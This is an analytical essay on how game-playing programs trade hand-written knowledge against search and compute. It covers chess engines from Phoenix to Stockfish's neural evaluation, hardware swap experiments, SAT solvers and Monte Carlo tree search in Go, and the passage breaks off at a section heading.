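The slope of the curve shows how much search a program can give up in return for more knowledge without playing worse. If both inputs have diminishing returns, the curve bows towards the origin. A program with little knowledge can then give up a lot of search for one more useful term, while a program with a hundred terms can give up only a little. However, knowledge has no natural unit, so how far the curve bows depends on how the vertical axis is drawn. Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring how much Elo one specific body of knowledge adds at different search depths.

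### Adding knowledge to Phoenix, and taking it out

Schaeffer (1984) asked which chess knowledge was important and whether a program could have too much. He reported preliminary results from matches between programs with different amounts of knowledge. Schaeffer and Marsland described two series of such matches in a 1985 companion paper, *The Utility of Expert Knowledge*.

The experimenters divided the expertise in Phoenix into eight routines. The first series began with a version that had only the tactics routine. It played a match against each of seven versions that had one more routine. They added the most successful routine to the base version and repeated the process with the remaining six, then five, until none were left. The second series started from the full program and removed routines one at a time. Each series took 28 matches of 20 games, so the two series totaled 1,120 games.

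Every version searched to 5 plies, and each opponent played both colours from ten positions taken ten moves into a game. Play stopped at checkmate, at a draw or when Phoenix classified the position as an endgame. Another program, Cray Blitz, scored these endgame positions from 0 to 1, with a full point for being at least a pawn ahead.

Schaeffer and Marsland assigned the tactics-only program a rating of 1110. All the routines together raised its predicted rating to 1786, close to the 1840 that Phoenix had earned in tournaments. Almost half of the increase came from the routine for space and mobility, which was the simplest to write and which they said required no real expert knowledge. The three largest routines, which contained the most rules, produced the three smallest gains.

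The increase of 676 points equals about 2.7 plies at the 250 points per ply that Schaeffer and Marsland quote from Thompson's work. At Belle's multiplier, that is roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. This overstates the practical value somewhat, because the matches fixed the search depth and didn't count the extra calculating time used by the versions with more knowledge.

The pawn-structure routine seemed to weaken the program. A version with tactics, mobility and centre control won 11.15 to 8.85 against a copy that also had the routine, and the full program often played better without it. Schaeffer and Marsland suggested that Phoenix lacked the basic knowledge needed to use the routine, or that they had programmed it badly. The match design may also have put the routine at a disadvantage. Good pawn structure often helps in the endgame, but these games stopped there, so the benefit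 counted only when Cray Blitz's assessment reflected it.

The value of a routine also depended on what other knowledge the program had. Mobility was the best first addition to the bare program, but pawn weaknesses was the most valuable routine to keep in the full one. The planning routine added little in the first series, but its benefits appeared in the second. This is an example, from a real program, of the order effect that makes curves for knowledge hard to draw.

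Schaeffer and Marsland concluded that returns diminish after mobility. That may be true, but their procedure would tend to produce a declining curve even if the routines were worthless. Suppose no routine had any effect and chance moved each match score by a typical 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo. The best of seven matches would then show an average gain of about 47 Elo, the best of four 36 and the best of two 20, while the single match at the end would show none. Chance on this scale can't explain the gain of about 300 Elo from mobility, but it could explain much of the pattern after that, and the score of a 20-game match can easily vary by more than 5 points. Schaeffer and Marsland warned that some statistical variability remained and that the results might be peculiar to one program.

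### Hitech and Lotech

Phoenix's routines were tested at only one search depth, so the results can't show whether knowledge helps more or less as search deepens. In 1990, Hans Berliner's team studied this question by varying both knowledge and depth. They compared their chess machine Hitech with Lotech, a version with less knowledge, at every depth from 4 to 9 plies. Each of the twelve versions played a 16-game match against every other version.

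Lotech gained an average of 232 Elo per ply and Hitech 195. At face value, Hitech's advantage from knowledge shrank by 37 Elo with each additional ply, or by 185 between 4 and 9 plies. Presumably, deeper search finds some of what the extra knowledge supplies.

The result may also reflect the difference in strength between the two programs. Hitech was presumably stronger at any given depth, and chess programs tend to gain less from another ply as they get stronger. Lotech's gains might have shrunk in the same way once it reached Hitech's level. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare the programs at equal strength as well as at equal depth.

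Heinz judged the results not statistically significant. By his formula, an even score in 16 games is compatible with a true advantage of about 186 Elo for either side, which is as large as the whole effect. The all-play-all format improves precision because each version played 176 games, but many of these were lopsided matches against opponents searching several plies deeper or shallower, which add little.

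### The noisy oracle

In 1997, Junghanns and Schaeffer revised the graph of the trade-off between knowledge and search and applied a new measure, the "noisy oracle", to chess, Othello and checkers. They reported that the evidence from all three games supported their graph, even though the early self-play curves in chess were straight.

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source that always returns the right answer. In a game, it would give the true value of any position, which is the perfect-knowledge end of the trade-off between knowledge and search. A noisy oracle is sometimes wrong. Treating an evaluation function as a noisy oracle gives a rough way to measure its knowledge, because a better function has less noise.

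A simple calculation, separate from their experiments, shows what follows. A program has to choose between two moves, and the better one is really worth 0.3 pawns more. The program's evaluation of each move contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that it picks the better move is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.3}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

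| Typical error σ, in pawns | Chance of picking the better move | Gain from halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 55% | – |
| 0.8 | 60% | 5 points |
| 0.4 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 86% | 15 points |
| 0.1 | 98% | 13 points |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 2 points |

Each halving of the evaluation error helps more than the last until the error is smaller than the difference in value between the moves, after which the returns shrink. If each extra ply cuts the error by a constant factor, returns to search follow the same pattern. That would fit the claim by Junghanns and colleagues that frequent errors hid diminishing returns in chess. Real errors are less regular than this. An evaluation function that overrates attacks, for example, may misjudge both moves in the same direction, so the errors cancel and the program still chooses correctly.

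### Checkers and Othello

The evidence for diminishing returns to search in checkers and Othello came from self-play by Chinook and by the Othello programs Bill and Keyano. Martin Fierz, who wrote his own checkers program, discussed the checkers result in a forum post titled *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*. According to Fierz (2003), the Chinook team's result was not statistically significant because they had played only 40 games per match, with an error of 5 or 6 percentage points as he remembered it. He repeated the experiment with much longer matches and got the same result, which was now significant.

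Fierz doubted the usual explanation, though. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and a program's search soon reaches positions in its endgame database, after which it makes no losing moves. Deeper search reaches the database earlier in the game, which leaves fewer moves on which the program can go wrong. The measured gain from searching deeper can therefore shrink even if the improvement per move stays the same. If two extra plies always remove a 1% chance of a losing move on each risky move, they save the program from a loss in 9.6% of games with ten risky moves, but in only 7.7% of games with eight.

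Something similar may happen in Othello, where each move fills one of 60 empty squares and a program can search the last part of the game to the end. Fierz inferred that if he was right, chess would not show diminishing returns, because a chess game typically contains many more moves before a database applies. Chess does show them, and not only because of draws. So his explanation may well hold for checkers, but diminishing returns can also have other causes.

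Chinook also provides an early test of how far search could go against the best human knowledge. In August 1992 it became the first program to play for a human world championship, losing to the checkers champion, Marion Tinsley, by four wins to two in a match of up to 40 games. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993), in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, concluded that existing brute-force techniques alone would not be enough to defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers. Six decisive games are weak evidence for that, since Tinsley would have won at least four of them about a third of the time even if the two had been equally strong. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved by computation that checkers is a draw with perfect play, so for that game the exhaustive-search end of the trade-off between search and knowledge is no longer hypothetical.

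### Whether knowledge loses its value as search deepens

Knowledge and search are substitutes if each adds less when the other is plentiful, and they reinforce each other if each adds more. Measuring gains in expected score instead of Elo can make them look like either, even when they don't interact. Suppose better knowledge adds 200 Elo to a program and deeper search adds 200, whether or not the program already has the other improvement. Against an opponent rated 400 Elo higher than the original program, either improvement alone raises the expected score from 9% to 24%, a gain of 15 percentage points, but both together raise it to 50%, a gain of 41, so they seem to reinforce each other. Against an opponent equal to the original program, either one raises the score from 50% to 76%, and both together raise it only to 91%, so they seem to be substitutes. The test therefore has to use Elo, though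 even Elo is unreliable when most games are drawn.

When a program has very little knowledge, adding knowledge and searching deeper clearly reinforce each other. A program that can recognise only checkmate gains almost nothing from searching a sixth ply in the opening, because hardly any line ends in mate that soon. Once it can also count pieces, searching the sixth ply helps it win material.

At greater search depths, the value of hand-written knowledge probably depends on how soon the outcome it predicts would occur. Deeper search can replace a rule about a threat two moves away, but it can't easily replace a rule about a weak pawn that will fall thirty moves later, and it may even help the program find the manoeuvres that exploit the weakness. If so, an average over a whole evaluation function mixes terms that lose value with depth and terms that keep it.

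Later chess experiments confirm that knowledge and search interact, but the direction of the effect is less clear. In *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, Sadikov and Bratko (2007) found that the amount of knowledge in a program influences when returns from search begin to diminish, which fits Guid and Bratko's result on the quality of the evaluation function.

The largest figures come from a test that a poster named CRoberson recalled in Lott's TalkChess thread, *Are there engine limitations that provide insight into importance of tactical training?* He had run it more than a decade earlier to prove that search speed and depth did not account for all the progress in chess programs. He reduced an engine's evaluation to its 1980s level and let the simplified version search 3 plies deeper. Engines rated around 2600 at the time still lost at least 600 points. He played 1,000 games with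 his program Telepath, and Robert Hyatt repeated the test with 32,000 games of Crafty.

If that is accurate, three extra plies did not come close to replacing twenty or so years of added knowledge, which still mattered at the depths those engines reached. The samples are also much larger than in the older tests. But the post doesn't make clear whether the extra plies came from the time saved by the simpler evaluation or whether he simply granted them. It also gives a single total for all the added knowledge, so it can't show whether later additions helped less than earlier ones.

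A direct test would have been too slow to be practical in the 1980s. Detecting a 20-Elo change in a routine's value between two depths takes about 2,300 games at each depth if there are no draws, and perhaps half as many if half the games are drawn. Phoenix took 55 hours to play 20 games, so the 4,600 games needed without draws would have taken it about a year and a half. A desktop machine could now play the same shallow games quickly, but the strongest chess programs have since replaced hand-written evaluation with learned evaluation, so their developers have little reason to run the test.

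## Stockfish: how much came from programs and how much from machines

Chess programs and the computers that run them improved together for decades, so the rising rating of the best program can't show how much each contributed. A swap experiment separates them by running an old program and a new one on both an old machine and a new one. Comparing the two programs on the same machine shows how much better programming added, and comparing the two machines running the same program shows how much faster hardware added.

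"Program" here means all the software: search techniques that would work in any board game, hand-written chess knowledge, and numerical constants that developers tuned by playing test games. A swap therefore separates software from hardware, which is not quite the same as separating knowledge from compute. Stockfish allows a closer look because its developers publish test results for each change, including changes to its evaluation function.

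### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop

The usual reference point is Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. It had 30 120-MHz processors and 480 chips built only for chess, while a common home computer of the time had a single 300-MHz processor. Six games are too few to estimate Deep Blue's rating precisely, and its score is consistent with a rating anywhere from about 140 Elo below Kasparov's to about 310 above. AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-run trends in AI, points out that the win does not show Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

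In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He ran 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation function, against slower copies of itself and older programs. He imitated slower hardware by reducing the number of nodes Stockfish could search. He used old benchmarks to convert node counts into processor speeds, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and those speeds into calendar years.

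At about 100,000 MIPS, the speed of a 2019 machine, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell below 3,000 at a few thousand MIPS and below 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486 processor of 1994 runs at 70 MIPS at 100 MHz, so by this estimate, a desktop computer on sale three years before Deep Blue's win could have matched Kasparov by running Stockfish 8. Hippke put the advantage of modern programs at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The advantage shrinks on even older machines, because no program can do much with so little calculation.

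Hippke thought his compute figures were off by less than 50% and his dates by up to two years. An error in the ratings would matter more. Stockfish 8 lost about 550 Elo when slowed 1,500-fold, or about 52 Elo per halving of speed. If its rating were 200 points too high relative to Kasparov's, it would need a machine about 15 times as fast to match him, although the correction would be smaller if each halving lowers the rating by more than average at such low speeds. An error of that size is possible because Kasparov's rating came from games against people and Stockfish 8's came from games against programs. Hippke also left the program's memory unchanged, which he said may be unrealistic for very old machines.

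Hippke called the gap a *hardware overhang*, meaning that computers are already fast enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. Once somebody writes a better program, every existing machine can run it, so performance can jump without new hardware. He was thinking of AI systems that take far more compute to build than to run, because a finished system could then run on many slower machines at once.

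Part of the overhang in chess was probably out of reach in 1994. Stockfish's developers tune it with huge numbers of test games, and no chess programmer in 1994 had the computing power to do the tuning that went into Stockfish 8. The overhang also depends on the method. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a large neural network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium in Hippke's estimate, and Stockfish 8 needed half as much compute to reach that rating. Some networks are too large to run on old machines.

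Sutton was criticizing hand-built knowledge, not better search. Hippke took him to be claiming that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less, which a factor of 100 to 1,000 would refute. The experiment changed the whole program at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better search and how much from better chess knowledge.

### Old programs on new machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine. He wanted to divide progress among better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A new program may contain techniques that help only in a deep search, and those techniques would be of little use on an old machine.

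Christiano proposed two matches to measure this. In the first, the old program runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. The saving measures improvement at the task the old program was written for. In the second, the new program runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to catch up. That amount also includes adaptation to newer hardware. In Christiano's invented example, the new program can win with 1% of the old machine's compute, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute. Someone could then truthfully report either a hundredfold or a ten-thousandfold improvement in software.

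An early version of Fritz was the obvious choice for the old program, but nobody got a result for it. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, explained that versions before 2001 use a private interface that modern match software can't operate. He instead used Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 14 on a modern computer.

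A thousand straight losses give only a lower limit on the gap. Rebel's real chance of a draw could have been as high as 3 in 1,000, which corresponds to a gap of about 1,130 Elo. Stockfish 13's rating is also about that far above the one Rebel earned on a 90 MHz Pentium. Taken literally, the result means that Rebel gained nothing from 25 years of faster hardware, which is hard to believe when other programs gained so much from each doubling. The Elo formula may not hold for gaps this large. The programs also played without opening books, so many of the games may have been nearly identical.

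Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about 8 times as fast as one from 2013. Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo when given 8 times the compute, and needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. On equal hardware, Stockfish 13 led by 379 Elo on a rating list that covers many programs, and by 631 in the Stockfish project's own tests between versions. Hippke divided 189 by each of these leads and concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress and better programs 50% to 70%.

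That division understates the program's contribution. Both leads come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the better program. The 189 points from the faster machine should be added to each lead before calculating shares.

| Measure | Better program | Faster machine | Program's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, list of many programs | 379 | 189 | 67% |
| Elo, Stockfish's own tests | 631 | 189 | 77% |
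| Doublings of compute | 5 | 3 | 63% |

The last row avoids the disagreement between the two Elo scales by counting the new program as five doublings, since 2⁵ = 32. The Elo rows assume that Stockfish 13 would also have gained 189 points from the faster machine. Stronger programs usually gain less, so the program's share is probably even higher.

All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke's sample command plays only 100 games. If each figure came from one such run and 60% of the games were drawn, the margin of error would be about 43 Elo either way. The factor of 32 could then be anything from 20 to 50, a wider range than the 30 to 35 he gave.

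Before running this test, Hippke told Christiano that he expected about 70% of the gain over 25 years to come from better algorithms. He based this partly on Stockfish, which had gained 700 Elo in about eight years at constant compute, compared with 375 Elo from faster hardware at 70 Elo per doubling of speed. He wrote that hardware had become 400 times as fast over that time, but at that rate a gain of 375 Elo corresponds to hardware only about 40 times as fast. The processors he later compared differed in speed by a factor of 8, which would yield 210 Elo. Another participant warned that both of Hippke's Elo figures were probably too high, because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate the differences.

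Christiano's suspicion about adaptation looks right, though the evidence is rough. Rebel 6 was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Hippke estimated a rating of 2,850 for Stockfish 8 on the slower 486, so two decades of programming added at least 435 Elo on a slow machine. On a modern machine, Stockfish 14 led Rebel by far more. Stockfish's developers put version 14 at least 400 Elo ahead of version 7, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Newer programs seem to gain a larger advantage on faster machines, much as Stockfish 17's advantage over Stockfish 14 grew with thinking time. In both cases, tuning is only one possible cause.

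Faster hardware alone could have made a 1990s chess program much stronger, but perhaps not as strong as a modern program at any practical price. How much credit software gets depends on which level of play the experimenter chooses as the target.

### The same swap in SAT solving

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new programs and machines, using SAT solvers instead of chess engines. A SAT solver takes a logical formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true, or proves that there are none. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory per formula, for 200 formulas, on a Pentium III from 1999 and on a Xeon server from 2019.

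| Solver | Formulas solved, 1999 machine | Formulas solved, 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 47% of the formulas on the old machine, and the old solvers solved 40% on the new machine. Each group had 124 formulas that at least one of its three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

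There is probably no single way to split the gain between solvers and machines. In the two historical pairings, old solvers on the old machine averaged 26%, and new solvers on the new machine averaged 96%. Better solvers added about 20 percentage points on the old machine and about 55 on the new one. The S-shape of a percentage scale explains only part of this difference. If the two improvements had worked independently on the log-odds scale, which underlies Elo, the success rate would have reached 62%. The other 34 points required both the new solvers and the new machine, so they can't be credited to either alone.

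MapleSat19's results suggest the kind of adaptation Christiano had in mind. It had won a 2019 competition and was the best solver on the new machine, but it was the worst of the three new solvers on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected that its data structures, its policies for learning and restarting, and strong tuning for modern hardware played a part. They decided against an open contest because developers would optimise their solvers for old machines and distort the comparison.

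Their choice of old solvers also affected the outcome. Around 2000 the field moved from plain backtracking, in which a solver tries values and retreats when they fail, to clause learning, in which it also records why they failed to avoid repeating the mistake. All three old solvers in the table already used clause learning, so the comparison misses most of the gain from that change. The experimenters also ran solvers of both kinds that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. Twenty years of hardware progress did not help his backtracking solver, which solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one, but his clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. The contrast was smaller when another program simplified the formulas first, which raised the backtracking solver's total on the new machine to 45.

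### Hand-written evaluation, a few Elo at a time

Until 2020, Stockfish relied on a hand-written evaluation function. Developers tested each proposed change on Fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one. A test runs until the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses set in advance, such as no gain and a gain of 4 Elo.

Individual rules affected playing strength so little that these tests became very long. In March 2016 a developer simplified the bonus for passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn ahead to stop them. *Dev Builds » 20160302-1910*, from Next Chess Move, a site that tests successive Stockfish builds, lists 86,114 fast games, of which the simpler version won 16,063 and lost 15,921, a gain of 0.6 Elo, plus or minus 1.4. Two months later another developer simplified the rule for doubled pawns. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds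 » 20160513-1101* reports that the new version finished 13 wins ahead after 102,352 games at the slower of two speeds. At a minute per game, that test would have taken one computer 71 days. Phoenix's 20-game matches could not have detected changes this small.

Small gains still added up. In 20,000 games at Next Chess Move, a build from January 2013 scored 286 Elo below Stockfish 7, from the start of 2016. That is a gain of about 95 Elo a year, including improvements to both the search and the evaluation. Hippke put Stockfish 11, from January 2020, about 150 Elo above Stockfish 8, from late 2016, a gain of nearly 50 Elo a year. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that progress had slowed but not stopped.

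### The learned evaluation of 2020

On 6 August 2020 the developers added a second way to score positions, a small neural network known as NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"). Programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, used the design first. The network's inputs describe which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Even so, it cut search speed by about half, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from the Chessprogramming Wiki.

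The extra accuracy of the NNUE evaluation helped Stockfish much more than the lost speed hurt it. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two test results against the hand-written evaluation, with the rest of the program unchanged.

| Time for the whole game (plus increment per move) | Processor threads | Games | Drawn | Wins per loss | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (+0.1) | 1 | 60,000 | 45% | 2.8 | 93 |
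| 20 seconds (+0.2) | 8 | 40,000 | 61% | 4.8 | 89 |

The Elo gain is nearly the same in both tests, but the network won almost five games for each loss in the test with more compute, compared with fewer than three in the other. Draws held down the Elo gain in the test with more compute. When draws are ignored, better evaluation became more valuable as the search went deeper. Part of the reason may be that halving the speed reduces strength less in a deep search. The Hitech experiment of 1990 was too small to settle whether evaluation and search depth interact in this way.

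The network replaced hand-written rules, but it initially drew on human knowledge. The developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions searched to a moderate depth, so it learned to predict the result of a search without running one. To the extent that those searches used the hand-written evaluation, the network learned from the old rules. Later training data came from Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. Stockfish's developers reported that by version 18 the training could draw on more than 100 billion positions. By then, computation done before the game had replaced most of the work people once did writing and testing rules.

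### How big a step it was

The network shows up as a clear jump when Stockfish's strength is plotted change by change. It gained about fifty times as much Elo as another patch from the same month, which switched to the hand-written evaluation more often when few pawns remained. That patch gained about 1.8 Elo in tests, according to Next Chess Move's *Adjust NNUE usage based on number of pawns in position*.

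The step is smaller when measured in years of progress. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the whole September 2020 release about 130 Elo ahead of its predecessor. Stockfish's developers calculated an average gain of about 80 Elo a year over the five years to version 14, so the release represents a little over a year and a half of progress at that rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also measures jumps in years of earlier progress. On the Swedish rating list, it found no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and one notable jump of four years, in 2008. By that standard, the most important change to Stockfish's evaluation was modest. However, draws compress the Elo figures, and Stockfish's developers expected version 12 to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11.

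Stockfish was still improving by nearly 50 Elo a year when it adopted the network. At that rate, the old approach would have needed about two years to match the gain from that one change, assuming its progress slowed no further. The change of method was important because it created more room for improvement. By January 2024 the developers rated the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in a Lichess forum post, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. That gap somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the developers had stopped improving the hand-written code in 2020. Someone who extrapolated from the record of small gains in 2019 could not have predicted the jump or the further gains the network made possible.

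### The removal of the old code

The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for five releases, partly because they hoped it would suggest further inputs for the network, and deleted it in 2023. The note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* describes it as probably the best of its class and about a quarter of Stockfish's code. By then the program used it only in positions nearly decided by a large material advantage, where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by an estimated 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo, with error margins of about 1.

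The hand-written rules add those 2 Elo to a program that already has the network, which captures much of the same knowledge. They would add far more to a program without a network, as Phoenix's routines did, so the small loss doesn't mean that the rules were wrong or that writing them was a waste.

The note also suggested that the deletion might lead to a faster but less accurate network for easily decided positions. Stockfish 16.1 added such a network, smaller than the main one, but the developers removed it in version 19 because it had underperformed in some of those positions.

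### Hand-designed inputs return

In November 2025 the developers gave the network a new kind of hand-designed input, called "threat inputs", which encode which pieces attack which others. If a white rook and a black queen stand on the same file with nothing between them, a network that receives only piece positions has to learn to work out that the rook attacks the queen. Threat inputs supply that fact directly. Three other chess programs, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, had already adopted the idea, and the Stockfish version took more than half a year of work. The Elo gains below come from the test results listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025).

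| Thinking time | Games | Won | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 63,424 | 16,956 | 16,591 | 2.0 (±1.4) |
| Long | 27,876 | 7,417 | 7,110 | 3.8 (±2.0) |
| Very long | 12,458 | 3,353 | 3,102 | 7.0 (±2.7) |

The gain appears to grow with thinking time, as expected if the new inputs make the program more accurate but slower. The true trend is somewhat weaker than the figures suggest, because a test that stops as soon as it succeeds tends to overstate the gain, especially when it stops early.

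The processor mattered more than the thinking time. On ARM chips, used in phones and many laptops, the developers measured a gain of 13.9 Elo over 73,728 games. A few days earlier, a poster in the TalkChess thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) had quoted developers as finding about 15 Elo on ARM and none so far on x86, used in most desktop computers. The same chess knowledge can therefore add several times as much strength on one processor as on another, presumably because the extra calculation slows some chips more.

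Since then the developers have removed some of these inputs and added others. In February 2026 they removed inputs that recorded attacks on a king, and tests in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) found no loss of strength. In April they added inputs for pawns that push against other pawns. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) work out to a gain of about 2.5 Elo in short games and 1.4 in long ones. Version 19, released in 2026, also has new inputs for pairs of pawns. Stockfish's developers say it is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, but that figure covers every change, and they don't give a separate one for the inputs.

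These inputs are hand-built knowledge in a narrower sense than the old evaluation was, because people choose only which features to include, such as attacks and blocked pawns, and the network learns in training how much each one is worth. The inputs also follow from the rules of chess and require no expert judgement. A larger network could presumably work them out from the positions of the pieces, so supplying them mainly saves compute.

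Gains under the new method have mostly been small again. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports that a build from 1 September 2026 scored 131 Elo (±13) above 2022's Stockfish 15 over 500 games. That is about 30 Elo a year, although the newer version won five games for each one it lost, with nearly half drawn.

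## Go: long plateaus broken by changes of method

Chess programs improved for decades by combining deep search with a hand-written evaluation function, but this method failed in Go. Go programs built on hand-written rules stayed far below good amateurs until 2006, when a new kind of search brought large gains. Programs using learned neural networks then surpassed the best professionals in 2016 and 2017.

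In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, known as its liberties. At the end, each side scores the points its stones occupy or surround, and White usually gets an extra 7.5 points for moving second. The half point rules out tied scores, so Go doesn't have the draws that compress Elo gains in chess.

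### Why the chess recipe failed

After one move by each side, a chess game can be in 400 different positions and a Go game in about 130,000 (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). A plain two-ply search from an empty Go board therefore examines as many positions as a typical chess search of three to four plies.

Go also lacks a quick way to score a position. Chess programs can add up the values of the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for dozens of moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, states that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn from game records or self-play.

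Programs such as The Many Faces of Go and GNU Go relied on hand-written knowledge, combining patterns of stones with rules about which groups were safe. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, beat The Many Faces of Go after giving it a head start of 29 stones. Nine stones is normally a very large handicap. Games like this show how weak the programs were, but they measure year-to-year progress only crudely, so the flat part of Go's history is less well measured than the jumps.

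Machine learning did not help much while it depended on human concepts. NeuroGo, an early neural-network program, learned from self-play, but its network was designed around human concepts such as connected groups and territory. It reached only a weak amateur level, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

### Monte Carlo tree search

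The method that broke the plateau judges a position by playing many quick games from it to the end. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, set out a simple version called UCT. The program stores a tree of positions, recording how many simulated games passed through each one and how many of those it won. Each simulated game goes as follows:

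1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest scores, calculated from the stored results.
2. When it reaches a position with no stored results, it adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays quick, largely random moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. It updates the counts for every position it passed through in the tree.

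When time runs out, the program plays the move it has simulated most often. The score in step 1 is

$$\frac{w}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of simulated games that tried the move, *w* is the number of those that the side to move won, and *N* is the number of simulated games that reached the position. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose one move has won 36 of 60 simulated games and another 5 of 10. The first scores 0.60 + 0.38 = 0.98 and the second 0.50 + 0.92 = 1.42, so the program tries the second again, although it has won less often.

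Monte Carlo tree search needs no evaluation function, because every simulated game ends in a position that the rules can score. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, by Gelly and Silver, reports that MoGo, with two refinements to the method, became the first program to reach dan (master) level on the small 9 by 9 board. Progress on the full board took longer. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), still described programs as far weaker than the best humans, though the gap had narrowed a great deal.

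### What twice as many simulations bought

Bourki and colleagues played MoGo against itself, giving one side twice as many simulations per move. The Elo figures below follow from their win rates.

| Simulations per move | Score, 9×9 board | Elo gain | Score, 19×19 board | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 v 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 v 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
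| 512,000 v 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, doubling the simulations at 256,000 gained less than a sixth as much as doubling them at 1,000. Draws can't explain the difference, and neither can near-perfect play, because these programs were much weaker than professionals. On the small board, near-perfect play could have a similar effect to draws, because the colour favoured by the bonus points would always win and each program would score half. Bourki and colleagues add that gains are much smaller against people or other kinds of program than in self-play.

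They traced part of the problem to capturing races, in which two neighbouring groups can each survive only by capturing the other. When moves are nearly random, the group that should lose such a race often wins. Running more simulations makes the resulting estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

In one test position that a beginner could solve, the right move was to play in a capturing race. MoGo found a good move in 32% of trials with 1,000 simulations. More compute made MoGo worse in a second position, where Black had already won the race and playing there again wasted a move. It avoided this mistake every time with 1,000 simulations but only 58% of the time with 30,000.

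Bourki and colleagues then added a solver for capturing races. When they gave extra credit to the moves it recommended, the success rate in the first position rose from 32% to 79%. But no version with the solver scored more than 50% against the ordinary program in complete games, because the solver calculated who would win a race but not how the race affected the rest of the board.

Later programs did better by improving the simulated games. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search* tested ten leading programs of 2012 and 2013 on other local situations that are hard for tree search. A few of the best could apparently solve most of them by simulating better moves, though searching the whole board rarely solved them.

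### What patterns added

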